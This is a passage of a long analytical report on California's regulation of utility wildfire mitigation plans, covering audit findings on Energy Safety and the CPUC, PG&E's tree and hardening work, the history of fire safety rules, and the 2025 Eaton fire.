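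A regulator that learns nothing new may still face pressure to make its requirements more specific, and the easiest place to find details is in the firms' own plans. It can require what most firms already do, which will provoke few objections. With the three utilities above, that could mean a minimum of 50%, and still no requirement for idle lines. The regulator can also ask for longer plans with more headings, because officials who can't judge an inspection programme can still check whether a plan describes one. Either way, the rules multiply while the information gap stays the same, or widens as the firms keep learning.

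Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions fail, such as limits on the computing power used to train a model or a list of capabilities that models may not have. But they think this approach suits cases where adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can specify them. A regulator that has learned little will struggle to specify them. It could still enforce a limit on computing power, which requires much less understanding of the model. Such a limit would be crude and block some harmless systems, so the case for it depends on how bad the worst outcomes could be.

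### Signs of learning and drift

Outsiders can't directly observe whether a regulator is learning, but they can compare successive versions of its requirements. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty in force since 1989 to phase out CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals, is a good example of learning. De Burca and colleagues present it as a model of experimentalist governance.

One sign is that later requirements are stricter. The Protocol set an initial schedule for cutting the chemicals and let its members adjust the controls and add new substances. With safety plans, extra paperwork can easily be mistaken for strictness, so a useful test is whether a firm that only just met the old requirement would have to change what it does in the field to meet the new one. If it would only have to rewrite its plan, the new requirement is longer but not stricter.

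Another sign is that the requirements make firms comparable. Countries in the Protocol report their annual production, imports and exports of the same regulated chemicals. The three utilities' figures would be much less useful if each had its own definition of "risky equipment". Suppose Firms A and B each have 1,000 poles. A calls 200 of them risky and inspects 180, or 90%. B calls 600 risky and inspects 360, or 60%. B looks worse although it inspects twice as many poles. If firms are still choosing their own definitions after several rounds of plans, the regulator has probably not been comparing the firms seriously.

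Each change should also be traceable to evidence. Under the Protocol, members reassess the controls every four years using the findings of expert panels, and technical committees study whether substitutes work, partly by visiting plants. The committees can allow exemptions for essential uses that have no substitute yet, so learning can also loosen a requirement if the evidence supports it. A wildfire regulator might raise the inspection minimum from 60% to 75% and cite fires that started on uninspected equipment, which anyone can look into. But if its only reason is that most utilities' plans already promise 75%, the regulator is just adopting what the industry had already decided to do.

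## What official audits found about California's wildfire plans

California's regulators can refuse a utility's wildfire mitigation plan, penalise a utility that fails to carry it out, and issue a certificate that may be worth billions of dollars after a fire. *Electrical System Safety* (2022), a report by the California State Auditor, found that Energy Safety had approved plans that it had itself found seriously deficient, and that the agency that can fine utilities had not fined any of them over violations found in its audits. During the same years, a federal court monitor inspected PG&E's work in the field, so we can compare the company's plans with what its crews did.

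### How the scheme works

From 2016 to 2020, electrical equipment started about 10% of the wildfires in the area protected by the state fire agency, but those fires accounted for 19% of the burned land. Power lines tend to fail in high winds, which also spread the fire. California courts make a utility pay for property damage from a fire that its equipment started, even if the utility was not negligent. Strict liability gives utilities a strong reason to prevent fires, but the damages from one bad fire season can ruin a company. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, less than three months after one of its lines started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise.

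The Legislature passed the main laws behind the scheme in 2018 and 2019. They divide the work between Energy Safety and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), as the CPUC's *Resolution SPD-20* (2024) explains. Energy Safety approves or denies each plan and checks whether the utility carries it out, and the CPUC ratifies the approvals. If a utility falls short, Energy Safety can recommend enforcement, but only the CPUC can impose a penalty. Energy Safety was a division of the CPUC until July 2021.

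Much of a wildfire plan consists of targets, such as how many miles of line the utility will "harden" (mostly by covering or burying bare wires) and how many miles it will clear of dangerous trees. The utility must also explain how it uses its risk estimates to choose where to work first, and say when it will cut off power in dangerous weather.

The CPUC decides who pays for a plan in proceedings separate from the plan's approval, as it noted in *Resolution WSD-021* (2021), which ratified PG&E's 2021 plan. This separation has caused confusion about money. A contractor working for the CPUC questioned nearly $2.5 billion of the three largest utilities' wildfire spending, finding that customers had already paid for the work through their rates or that the utilities hadn't documented otherwise. The utilities disputed many of these findings.

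The three largest utilities, PG&E, Southern California Edison (Edison) and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), belong to the Wildfire Fund, which the state set up in 2019 and intended to cover about $21 billion in claims. When one of them causes a major fire, the fund covers claims in a year above $1 billion or the utility's required insurance, whichever is greater. The utility must later repay any costs that the commission decides were not "just and reasonable".

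If a utility has a valid safety certificate, the commission presumes that it acted reasonably, and the law caps what it must repay the fund if the commission concludes otherwise. Suppose the fund pays $5 billion after a fire and the commission finds that the utility acted unreasonably. The utility must repay all $5 billion if it has no certificate, but only $3 billion if it has one and the cap is, say, $3 billion. The cap does not apply if the fund's administrator finds that the utility consciously or wilfully disregarded other people's safety. Energy Safety stresses that a certificate does not shield a utility from liability, and people who lost their homes can still claim compensation.

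Energy Safety has little discretion over which utilities get a certificate. Under *Public Utilities Code section 8389*, its director "shall issue" one to any utility that provides the required documentation, which includes evidence of an approved plan, a safety committee on the board, executive pay that rewards safety, and implementation of the utility's current plan. A utility can still meet every condition in a year when its equipment starts a catastrophic fire.

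### Certificates for deficient plans

Using files, data and interviews, the auditor examined the three largest utilities' safety certifications for 2020. It found that Energy Safety had identified at least one "Class A" deficiency, the most serious grade, in each utility's plan. None of the utilities had shown how it used its risk estimates to make decisions, so none could show that it was dealing with its most dangerous power lines first.

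Energy Safety gave all three plans a "conditional approval", a term that does not appear in the law on wildfire plans, and told the utilities to file remedial plans. It judged all three remedial plans insufficient, but the utilities still received their certificates. Energy Safety's director told the auditor that a conditional approval counted as an approval under state law and had never depended on the remedial plans.

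In October 2020 the federal monitor reported that PG&E had done most of its 2019 enhanced tree work in relatively low-risk parts of its fire-prone territory, and none of the enhanced inspections it had planned for transmission structures in its highest-threat areas. Energy Safety mentioned these concerns in the letter granting PG&E its certificate, and said that the company had met the minimum legal requirements. The auditor accepted that the law did not let Energy Safety refuse a utility a certificate for failing to carry out an earlier plan, and criticised the law for this.

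A utility must show that it is implementing its current plan, but Energy Safety judges this while the work is still under way. The auditor gave the dates for one utility.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The utility files its 2020 plan |
| June 2020 | Energy Safety approves the plan |
| July 2020 | The utility applies for a certificate |
| January 2021 | Energy Safety issues the certificate, valid for one year |
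| March 2021 | The utility reports on its own compliance with the 2020 plan |
| January 2022 | The certificate expires |
| September 2022 | Energy Safety's finding on compliance with the 2020 plan is due |

The finding was therefore due eight months after the certificate had expired. Energy Safety took even longer. Its *Wildfire Mitigation Plan Performance Assessment*, which lists all its compliance reports, shows none on a 2020 plan before December 2022. The report on PG&E's 2020 plan came out in February 2023, about 26 months after the end of the year it covered. PG&E's delay was 32 months for 2021, 25 for 2022 and 19 for 2023.

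In its *Annual Report on Compliance for 2022 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2023), filed three months after the year ended, PG&E wrote that it had "substantially complied". Nearly two years later, Energy Safety (2025) found that PG&E had completed 129 of 139 activities, failed at eight, and supplied too little information to judge the other two. A 93% completion rate may well count as substantial compliance, but seven of the eight failures concerned vegetation, and contact between trees and power lines is one of the main ways that utilities start fires.

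### Where PG&E did the work

The federal monitor had powers that neither state agency had, because PG&E was on criminal probation. A jury convicted the company in 2016 of felonies connected with a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, and the court appointed a monitor the following year. After the fires of 2017 and 2018, the judge added wildfire prevention to the monitor's duties and ordered field inspections. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attached the monitor's final report to its *Request for Critiques* (2021).

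The monitor's team made unannounced visits to places where PG&E said it had finished its tree work. In the summer of 2019, over half of the stretches of line that the team inspected did not meet the company's own specification. PG&E rewrote its instructions and retrained its workers, and by 2021 the team found that 99.5% of the trees tall enough to hit a line complied in areas that had received enhanced work, compared with 98.6% in the much larger area that had received only routine work. Applying these rates to all of PG&E's high-threat territory, the monitor estimated that the company had missed about 60,000 trees in 2021. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows that a high compliance rate can still leave many missed trees, any one of which could start a catastrophic fire.

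The location of the work was a bigger problem than its quality. PG&E's enhanced programme, which goes beyond the legal minimum, covered only a small part of its high-threat territory each year, so the benefit depended heavily on choosing the right part. According to PG&E's own risk model, only 18.6% of the enhanced work in 2019 was in the riskiest tenth of that territory. In 2020 the share fell to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from choosing places at random. PG&E still largely met its targets because miles anywhere in the high-threat areas counted towards them, which the monitor called "formalistic compliance".

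In 2021 the share rose to over 80%. The monitor credits a committee that PG&E's new chief risk officer set up in late 2020 to make sure the most dangerous places came first. PG&E was also under strong outside pressure. The monitor had told the court about the problem in October 2020, and in February 2021 Energy Safety published an audit with a similar finding about the 2020 tree work. The commission used the audit to put PG&E under enhanced oversight, and required a corrective plan with progress reports every 90 days. In one report, PG&E (2021) reported that 97.2% of its enhanced tree work through September had been in the riskiest fifth of its areas. We can't tell how much each kind of pressure contributed, but all of it drew on checks of where crews had worked.

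The auditor also used the monitor's figures for line hardening. In its 2021 plan, PG&E promised to harden 180 miles of line, 80% of them (144 miles) in priority areas. By 4 November the company had hardened 168 miles, but only about 36.5 of them (22%) were in the riskiest fifth of its territory.

The 144 miles PG&E promised included lines in the riskiest areas, lines rebuilt after a fire, and lines where hardening would reduce the need for power shutoffs. The 36.5 miles it delivered include only lines in the riskiest areas, so the two figures can't be compared directly. To reach 80% of the 168 miles, PG&E needed about 134 miles of all three kinds together, so it could have kept its promise by adding about 98 miles of rebuilding and work to reduce shutoffs. According to the monitor, the 80% also applied to 2021 to 2023 as a whole, so PG&E had two more years to reach it.

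The more serious criticism is that PG&E could meet its hardening target without doing much work in the most dangerous places. In mid-2019 the company began counting rebuilt lines towards the target, including some that replaced lines burned in the Camp Fire, which PG&E's equipment had started. It typically finished rebuilds within a few months, partly because state agencies helped to speed up the permits, while other hardening projects took 12 to 18 months. The monitor reported that PG&E would have missed the target in both 2019 and 2020 without the rebuilt lines.

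PG&E's targets were also shrinking. The table compares its 2019 forecasts with its 2021 targets and shows how long the whole job would take at the 2021 pace.

| Work | Total miles | Miles a year in 2019 forecast | Target for 2021 | Years at 2021 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 7,100 | 600 | 180 | 39 |
| Enhanced tree work | 25,500 | 2,450 | 1,800 | 14 |

PG&E said its original hardening forecasts had been ambitious. The monitor found this explanation unsatisfactory because the company had proposed the forecasts itself. PG&E far exceeded another of its targets in 2021, when about 30% of the hardened miles were buried or removed, against a target of 10%. But the regulator approved the lower mileage targets, and a utility that met them would appear to be doing as well as one that had met the original targets.

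### Audits without penalties

The utilities commission runs its own inspections, which it calls audits, to check whether utilities follow its rules on building, inspecting and maintaining lines. Unlike the wildfire plans, these rules are standards that apply to every utility. The commission's manual called for an audit of every utility district once every five years, but between 2016 and 2020 the commission audited local distribution lines in fewer than 70% of districts.

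The places it missed included parts of Butte, Tehama and Shasta counties, where there had been major fires. The commission's programme manager said staff had been busy investigating fires, although she acknowledged this work had shrunk since 2019. She also said the commission considered risk when choosing districts, but could not produce any documents showing how.

Since 2014, commission staff have been able to issue penalties for violations found in audits, but by November 2021 they had not issued any. The commission did penalise utilities when it found the same kinds of violation while investigating an accident. In 2021 it fined a utility $2.5 million for nearly 55,000 violations of a rule on inspecting poles, or about $45 each. Two audits of distribution districts in 2020 had found more than 200 and about 2,400 violations of the same rule, and neither led to a fine. The commission also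 imposed a $50,000 penalty for a single violation of a rule on vegetation, while similar violations found in three audits led to no penalty.

The commission's staff argued that penalties do not necessarily improve compliance, and that notices of violation let a utility correct a fault quickly. But the commission did not go back to inspect repairs, and it did not always require evidence that the utility had made them. Sabel and Simon recommend punishing failures to carry out safety work heavily and unintended harm more lightly. The commission did nearly the opposite, so a utility that neglected its poles mainly faced consequences if one of them started a fire.

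### What utilities report about themselves

Energy Safety had 30 employees in January 2022, while the state's six main utilities had more than 47,000. Energy Safety relies on these utilities for most of its information. The auditor could not work out how many miles of line in high-threat areas the utilities had improved over five years, because neither Energy Safety nor the commission had the historical data. The auditor also could not confirm the figures on fires started by utility equipment, because the utilities had supplied them and there was nothing to compare them with.

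One source is the maturity survey, a questionnaire in which each utility assesses its own abilities. The 2020 version scored 52 abilities, including risk modelling and inspections, from 0 to 4. The scores are comparable across utilities only if the answers are accurate. Energy Safety also says it judged in 2020 whether each plan was appropriate for a utility at that level of maturity. A utility therefore has reason to overrate itself to look competent, but also to underrate itself to lower the regulator's expectations and leave room to show progress later.

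State law also requires an independent evaluator to review whether each utility complied with its plan. The utility hires the evaluator from a list of qualified firms that Energy Safety publishes, so a firm that wants more work from utilities has some reason to be lenient. The evaluator's findings do not bind Energy Safety. PG&E has also had an independent safety monitor, approved by the commission, since the federal monitor left in January 2022. Filsinger Energy Partners took on the role under a contract with PG&E and chooses what to examine in consultation with the commission.

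Energy Safety told the auditor that it had carried out more than 14,000 inspection activities in two years and ordered utilities to correct more than 500 defects and violations. Inspections can find a damaged pole or an overgrown tree, but they can't show whether a utility is working in the right places. Everyone depends on the utilities' own risk models to judge that, including the monitor, whose figures for work in the "riskiest" areas use PG&E's ranking.

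A typical risk model estimates how likely a stretch of line is to start a fire and how much damage the fire would do, then combines the two. The damage estimate is particularly weak for rare, very destructive fires. If 99 out of 100 fires on a line destroy no homes and the other destroys 5,000, a utility could use the average of 50 homes per fire, the typical result of none, or the worst case of 5,000. Its choice might move the line from the bottom of its risk ranking to the top.

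A few years of fire records are not enough to establish how often a fire becomes a catastrophe. PG&E reported about 259 fires from vegetation hitting its distribution equipment in high-threat areas between 2017 and October 2021. If one in 100 such fires became a catastrophe, we would expect two or three catastrophes in that time, and if one in 50 did, we would expect about five. Three or four catastrophes would fit either rate, although the danger is twice as great at the higher rate.

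Regulators have begun to address this weakness. When Energy Safety approved Edison's 2025 update, it asked the company to explore probability distributions, which show the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. In an August 2025 notice, Energy Safety (2025) told Edison that its risk method lacked independent review and that the company had not explained why it had enlarged the area it classed as severe risk. Energy Safety required answers before it would consider Edison's plan for 2026 to 2028.

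### Energy Safety's defence

Energy Safety disagreed with much of the auditor's report. Its strongest argument was that refusing a plan can be worse than accepting a poor one, because without an approved plan it could not hold a utility to the progress the utility had promised. It also argued that utilities' risk models were new and changing quickly, so demanding a "gold standard" that nobody had yet developed would have meant refusing plans for years. It had therefore used the 2020 plans to establish what each utility could do, then checked whether each later plan was better than the last.

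The auditor replied that it wanted Energy Safety to treat one subject, how a utility decides where to work first, as a "critical issue" that the utility must resolve before approval. It said it had not asked for a gold standard. It pointed out that unless a plan specifies the work and its location, nobody can later determine whether the utility did what it promised. The auditor's argument seems better, because an approved plan that is vague about location gives the regulator little to enforce. Energy Safety could also require changes without refusing a plan outright. From 2021 it sent plans with critical issues back for revision, and the utilities revised them.

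Energy Safety also defended its judgement of the 2021 plans. It had sent PG&E's plan back because the company had said too little about its new risk model, and it considered the revised model much better. It argued that deciding in advance how serious each kind of problem was would turn an expert review into a "check-box" exercise. But its own procedures already separated critical problems from deficiencies that could wait a year. One example of such a deficiency was "little discussion" of how a utility used its risk scores to decide on hardening. When the commission ratified PG&E's 2021 plan, Energy Safety still had 30 additional issues and 37 remedies for the company to address in its next plan.

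Energy Safety said the Legislature had designed the certificates to encourage investment. A certificate makes a utility a safer borrower, so it can raise money for safety work more cheaply. Energy Safety feared that withholding certificates as punishment would discourage that investment. It added that the latest compliance finding would be two or three years old and might have little to do with the utility's current methods. It also said it had other ways to deal with past failures, such as notices of violation and referrals to the commission.

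Refusing a certificate could make safety work more expensive just when a utility needs to do more of it, because a utility without one faces a much larger bill after a fire and its lenders will charge for that risk. But if utilities receive the certificate whether or not they carried out their last plan, it gives them little reason to do so. The auditor was also sceptical about referrals, given the commission's record on penalties. The state could have made the findings less dated, and so more relevant, by issuing its reports faster.

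Energy Safety also objected to procedure, saying that the auditor had blacked out about 30% of the draft it received, including passages about work its staff had done while they were part of the commission. The auditor replied that confidentiality law required the redactions. Energy Safety agreed that utilities should respond to outside reviews in their plans, but warned that monitors covering only one utility would lead to inconsistent plans. It also asked for time, because the certification system was less than three years old.

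The utilities commission was more conciliatory. It agreed to plan its audits around risk and said it would consider options for a schedule of penalties, but it was less open to common technical standards. The auditor had looked for rules elsewhere on hardening power lines and found few, although the Australian state of Victoria requires all new or replaced lines to be covered or underground. The commission worried that such standards for high-threat areas would limit flexibility and innovation. This is the usual argument for letting firms write their own plans, but covering bare wires is already a well-understood technique.

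### What changed after 2022

According to CalMatters (2022), the California State Auditor's report had no authority beyond informing the Legislature. The auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation 6 Responses* records that Energy Safety refused the proposal on critical issues in May 2022, September 2022, March 2023 and March 2024, each time in the same words. Energy Safety said its process "already ensures" that utilities focus on the areas of highest risk, but the auditor listed several of its own evaluations that contradicted this.

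The auditor had also asked the Legislature to deny certificates to utilities that had not substantially carried out their last assessed plan. The Legislature had not acted on this by October 2022, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses*. A 2025 law changed other parts of the scheme. It gives Energy Safety nine months to act on a plan, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Enacts New Electric Transmission Financing Programs and Adds to Its Wildfire* (2025), and requires utilities to file full plans at least every four years instead of every three, according to Foley & Lardner's *Wildfire Mitigation Under California SB 254 and Renewable Developers*.

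Energy Safety has meanwhile published findings on how far utilities carried out their plans for 2023.

| Utility | Targets met | Share | Energy Safety's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 58 of 60 | 97% | July 2025 |
| Edison | 46 of 51 | 90% | September 2025 |
| SDG&E | 38 of 48 | 79% | June 2025 |
| PacifiCorp | 34 of 44 | 77% | August 2025 |

These shares are a poor guide to which utility is safest, because each company has its own list of targets and a missed target counts the same whether it was trivial or vital. Energy Safety (2025) called SDG&E "largely successful" in removing risk as planned, although it missed ten targets. Energy Safety (2025) was more critical of Edison, which missed only five, because some of those mattered a great deal for wildfire risk. It also criticised the accuracy of Edison's records. Energy Safety (2025) attributed part of PacifiCorp's shortfall to two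 fires started by lightning. Energy Safety said PG&E's two missed targets had not hindered the company's ability to reduce risk. PG&E's list had also shrunk from 139 activities in 2022 to 60 targets in 2023, which makes its own results hard to compare from year to year.

The finding on Edison's 2023 work came more than eight months after the Eaton fire devastated a community in the company's territory in January 2025. By then Energy Safety was reviewing Edison's plan for 2026 to 2028, and this review was much tougher than the conditional approvals of 2020. In August 2025 Energy Safety listed ten critical issues and told Edison that it might deny the plan. Edison had committed to low targets while listing higher "strive targets" that it could probably reach. It had also used footnotes to weaken its promises to clear vegetation around poles, and had failed to disclose two trials of remote sensing.

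Economists would expect low targets like these when a utility chooses the targets that the regulator will judge it by. Missing a target counts against the company, so it has good reason to promise less than it can do. Edison revealed the gap itself by publishing the higher figures. The gap would be much harder to detect if a utility left its higher goals out of the plan.

Edison revised the plan, and Energy Safety (2026) approved it on 23 February, less than three weeks after approving PG&E's. The agency's latest annual compliance findings on both companies at the time were for 2023. Its audit of Edison's 2024 vegetation work, published a month after the approval, reported improvement on 12 of 13 initiatives and one outstanding deficiency, in work orders that Edison had left open (Energy Safety, 2026).

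## How wildfire safety standards developed, 2007 to 2026

In 2007, San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) equipment started the Witch Fire, which killed two people and destroyed more than 1,000 homes. The company paid $2.4 billion to settle claims from that year's power line fires, according to a 2015 California Senate background paper. In November 2008, the utilities commission opened a proceeding to write new fire safety rules for power lines. Four measures that California's large utilities now treat as basic were under consideration in the years that followed, and PG&E adopted three of them only in 2018.

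| Measure | First proposed or practised | Reached PG&E | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting every fire | 2008 | 2014 | 6 |
| Statewide fire-threat maps | 2008 | 2018 | 10 |
| Preventive power shutoffs | 2008, by SDG&E | 2018 | 10 |
| Blocking automatic reclosers | 1956 or earlier, by Edison | 2018 | at least 62 |

Most of what we know about the delays comes from *Deflect, Delay, Defer* (Worth, Pinchin and Sullivan, 2020), an investigation for the television programme *Frontline* that drew on hundreds of filings and more than a dozen interviews. The reporters were looking for resistance, so they picked proposals that the utilities had fought. Other proposals went more smoothly, including six in the CPUC's *Decision Adopting Regulations to Reduce Fire Hazards* (2012) on which the parties had reached a consensus.

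### Reporting every fire

In 2008 utilities had to report only fires that burned more than 100 acres. Joseph Mitchell, a physicist, and his wife Diane Conklin, a law school graduate, lived in an area burned by the Witch Fire. They formally proposed, as the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, that utilities report every fire their equipment started. Small fires are far more common than large ones and often have the same causes, so a record of them can reveal a dangerous type of equipment before it causes a catastrophic fire.

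PG&E objected that earlier attempts to collect such data had wasted everyone's time, and that disclosing its role in fires could expose it to new legal claims. It proposed instead that the utilities and the commission's safety staff jointly assess whether the existing data were adequate. In January 2012 the commission rejected both proposals but promised to return to the subject.

PG&E and Edison then argued that their field crews were not trained fire investigators. They accepted the rule in 2013, after negotiating changes that limited their liability, but still wanted it to apply only where the fire threat was "extreme" or "very high". SDG&E strongly supported the rule. In 2014, the commission required reporting of all fires.

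The delay ended because the advocates kept returning to the proposal and the utilities won concessions on liability, not because of a new disaster. The effect of the concessions fits the theory that firms share more information when it is less likely to be used against them in a lawsuit. Worth and colleagues report that by 2020 PG&E was calling the data "an invaluable tool". PG&E's *Fire Incident Data Collection Plan and Reporting Procedure* (2022) is 28 pages long.

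### Fire-threat maps

Mitchell's group and the commission's safety division also wanted detailed maps of where power lines were most likely to start destructive fires. SDG&E had already mapped its system. PG&E and Edison accepted the general idea but opposed many of the details. PG&E wanted the maps to be "simply a guideline", and Edison said statewide maps with detailed wind data would be costly and duplicate existing work.

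The commission adopted interim maps for Southern California in 2009 and postponed the statewide ones. Other rules depended on the maps. The 2012 decision, for example, required telephone and cable companies to patrol their equipment every year in the high-threat areas of Southern California, but only every two years in those of Northern California. The companies also had to carry out detailed inspections every five years in the south and every ten in the north.

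PG&E argued for years that the north faced much less danger from wind-driven fires than the south. It still said so in 2016, the year after its equipment started a 70,000-acre fire in Amador and Calaveras counties. By then PG&E and Edison no longer opposed statewide maps in principle, and the commission had opened a separate proceeding to finish them. The commission adopted the maps in January 2018, three months after fires started by power lines killed 44 people in Northern California.

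PG&E later said that the share of its territory in the high-risk category had risen from 15% to more than 50% in less than a decade. It attributed the increase to the climate, although better mapping may explain some of it. Mitchell complained that the final maps still lacked the detailed wind data he had originally asked for.

### Preventive shutoffs

A utility can prevent most fires from its lines by turning them off in dangerous weather. In 2008 SDG&E asked the commission for permission to do this. The commission refused at first and did not begin to allow shutoffs until 2012, so the regulator caused some of the delay in this case. Even in 2013, its safety staff objected to wording in SDG&E's fire plan that seemed to let the company decide on shutoffs by itself. The commission made SDG&E clarify that it would plan shutoffs only after filing an application with a cost-benefit analysis.

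The commission had reason to be careful, because blackouts can hurt people too. Mitchell's group also worried that utilities would cut power to make up for poor engineering and maintenance. The other large utilities had little interest in shutoffs. PG&E and Edison declined to take part in the proceeding that produced the first shutoff rules, and PG&E wrote in 2010 that "no company makes any money when it is forced to terminate power". In January 2018 a senior PG&E executive told state senators that the company was open to shutoffs but had no plans for them.

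In 2018 state investigators concluded that PG&E's equipment had caused 12 of the previous year's fires. That year the commission extended its shutoff rules, which had applied only to SDG&E, to every investor-owned electric utility in the state, as YubaNet reported. PG&E carried out its first major shutoff that October, affecting 60,000 customers. The company left its high-voltage transmission lines on, and in November one of them started the Camp Fire. In 2019 PG&E began including transmission lines in its shutoffs, and that October it cut off power to more than a million customers.

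California's rules cover how utilities must prepare for a power shutoff and warn people, but each utility still sets its own threshold for turning off a line.

### Automatic reclosers

When a branch hits a power line, a device called a recloser cuts the current and then tries to restore it. This avoids a long blackout if the branch has fallen clear. But if the line has broken and is lying in dry grass, restoring the current can start a fire. Utilities and state fire agencies described this danger in a joint field guide in 1989.

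The safer method is to block the recloser during the fire season and send a crew to check the line. Edison has done this since at least 1956, and SDG&E since its 2007 fires. At a 2015 hearing, state senator Jerry Hill asked the utilities about their practices. SDG&E and Edison said they had policies for blocking reclosers, and a PG&E senior vice president said his company's was "very similar to my colleagues'".

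PG&E had no formal policy, which became known only after October 2017, when one of its reclosers sent power back into a fallen line north of San Francisco. The resulting fire merged with four others that together killed three people. PG&E adopted a policy for its whole system in June 2018, after Hill wrote a bill to require one.

The regulator could have noticed the gap more than four years before the fire. When it summarised the utilities' fire plans in 2013, it described how Edison, SDG&E and two small utilities used their reclosers in dangerous weather, but it listed no such practice for PG&E. Anyone who compared the summaries could have asked PG&E about reclosers then.

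### PG&E decides whether it needs a plan

Those 2013 summaries came out of an early experiment with self-written plans. PG&E had opposed the idea in 2011, saying there was no need for a formal plan specific to fire prevention. In January 2012 the commission ordered utilities in Southern California to write one, but let those in Northern California determine whether they needed one.

The commission required each northern utility to estimate the chance, over 50 years, that wind gusts during a Red Flag Warning (an official alert for dangerous fire weather) would stress lines in its most fire-prone areas beyond what they were designed for. If that chance was 3% or more, the utility had to write a plan.

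This was a demanding test. A gust with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). For the 50-year chance to be below 3%, the gust would have to occur less often than about once in 1,600 years.

The commission had asked for the chance that gusts would exceed the limit at least once in 50 years. PG&E's *Advice Letter 4167-E* (2012) put it at 0.016% and concluded that a plan was "not necessary" for the company's northern territory. Mitchell's group explained that weather stations had recorded gusts above the limit in 33 hours over ten years, and that PG&E had divided this number by roughly 200,000 observations under Red Flag Warnings. The result was the share of dangerous hours in which gusts exceeded the limit, not the chance that they would do so at least once in 50 years. They had already done so repeatedly in ten years.

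In the CPUC's *Resolution E-4576* (2013), the commissioners agreed that PG&E's conclusion was "faulty". But PG&E had filed a plan anyway, partly because it has some lines in Santa Barbara County, which the commission counted as Southern California. The commissioners ordered PG&E to keep a plan for its whole territory and took no further action over the error.

The commissioners did not assess the quality of PG&E's plan. Worth and colleagues describe it as a six-page summary, and PG&E itself wrote that the plan collected existing programmes in a single document. Mitchell's group complained that, under the commission's reading of its own rules, a utility could comply by putting garden gnomes on its poles. The commissioners replied that nothing in the plans resembled garden gnomes, but that each utility could choose the measures it considered appropriate, so the quality of those measures was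 outside the scope of their decision.

The commissioners were stricter about one omission. Four of the five plans, all except SDG&E's, did not explain how the utility would identify gusts above its lines' design limits. The commissioners told those four utilities to add the explanation or ask for a change in the rule. PG&E, Edison and Bear Valley, a small mountain utility, asked for a change, and the CPUC's *Decision Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Petition to Modify* (2014) granted part of their request.

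The Legislature eventually replaced this scheme with requirements for wildfire mitigation plans, which it introduced in a 2016 law and expanded in 2018 and 2019, according to the CPUC. The senator behind the 2018 law was angry that PG&E had no legally binding plan when the 2017 fires began. PG&E's first plan under the new requirements, from February 2019, was 145 pages long and proposed spending at least $1.7 billion.

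### Why it took so long

The commission employed no wildfire prevention specialists between 2008 and 2018. Former staff told Worth and colleagues that it also had too few enforcement officers and was distracted by other disasters. Utility lawyers could attend every workshop for years, but the few fire officials who came had other jobs. John Todd, a deputy fire chief in Los Angeles County, expected the work to last a few months and eventually gave up.

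Mitchell and Conklin stayed involved, partly because the commission pays outsiders who contribute usefully to its proceedings. Mitchell estimates that they had received close to $700,000 by 2020. The payments gave them a financial interest in the process, but were small compared with the cost of the fires. Their group had also argued early for fire reporting, maps and plans for extreme wind, all of which the state later adopted in some form.

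With both shutoffs and reclosers, at least one other utility already had a safer practice, but PG&E adopted it only after a disaster. This does not prove that earlier adoption would have prevented any particular fire. During its October 2019 shutoffs, for example, PG&E kept power on in the transmission line that started the Kincade Fire in Sonoma County that month.

We also can't tell from these histories whether fixed rules would have worked better than plans. Fire reporting and the maps were attempts to write common rules, and they stalled in an ordinary rulemaking long before the modern plans existed. A regulator with no wildfire experts would have struggled with either approach. To compare the two, we would need similar utilities under different kinds of regulation, but California had only three large ones, all under the same commission.

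### How San Diego became the benchmark

By 2012 SDG&E owned 145 weather stations and employed two full-time meteorologists. It inspected equipment in its most dangerous areas more often than the rules required, and judged many of its employees partly on the success of its fire plan. It was also the most willing of the three large utilities to accept new rules, which is easier for a company that already does what they require. SDG&E had the smallest and simplest system, so its methods would not necessarily have suited PG&E.

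In 2013 the commissioners called SDG&E's plan "a reasonable model" and said they expected the other utilities to follow its lead. They did not specify which practices the others should copy, or by when. PG&E built most of its weather station network after the 2017 fires.

When Energy Safety sent back PG&E's plan for 2023 to 2025, it ordered the company to compare its treatment of hazardous trees with that of Edison and SDG&E. PG&E had to report the similarities and differences, explain the differences, and describe any changes it would make and when.

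The regulator can issue an order like this just by seeing that utilities' practices differ. The utility that receives it must then defend its choice. Because trees and terrain vary, a good explanation may be enough for the utility to keep its practice, so the order is weaker than a standard. Such orders are also limited to subjects that the regulator thinks to compare.

### The Eaton fire

On the evening of 7 January 2025, during a severe windstorm, a fire started beneath an Edison transmission tower in Eaton Canyon, above the Los Angeles suburb of Altadena. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. A line that had carried no power since 1971 soon became a suspected cause.

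Nineteen months later, the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026) gave the official finding that electrical arcing on the out-of-service tower had caused the fire. The department had investigated jointly with the state fire agency and hired electrical and metallurgical experts. According to KSL's *Southern California Edison tower sparked devastating LA County's Eaton fire, report finds*, two arcs in quick succession dropped burning material into dry vegetation, which caught fire in about 12 seconds.

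An idle line can become live through induction. The current in a live line creates a magnetic field, which can drive a current in a nearby line, and a surge makes the effect stronger. The idle line in Eaton Canyon ran alongside 12 live ones. The usual protection is to ground the idle line so that any unexpected current flows safely into the earth.

Edison had installed grounding equipment, but it was broken on the night of the fire, according to a court filing by victims' lawyers described in the Los Angeles Times' *Key takeaways from investigation into Edison's role in the deadly Eaton fire* (2026). In the filing, the lawyers said a part at the tower had only one of the four bolts it should have had. Official investigators also found broken equipment at one of the idle line's towers. An Edison lineman told them that it had been broken the year before, and that he didn't know why nobody had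 fixed it after an inspection. Edison said it was looking into the matter.

Edison had inspected the line every year, according to its spokesman, but neither the inspections nor its shutoff policy prevented the fire. Gusts at a nearby weather station reached 68 miles per hour shortly before the fire, but Edison said the energised lines in the canyon had not met its criteria for a shutoff.

#### What regulators knew about idle lines

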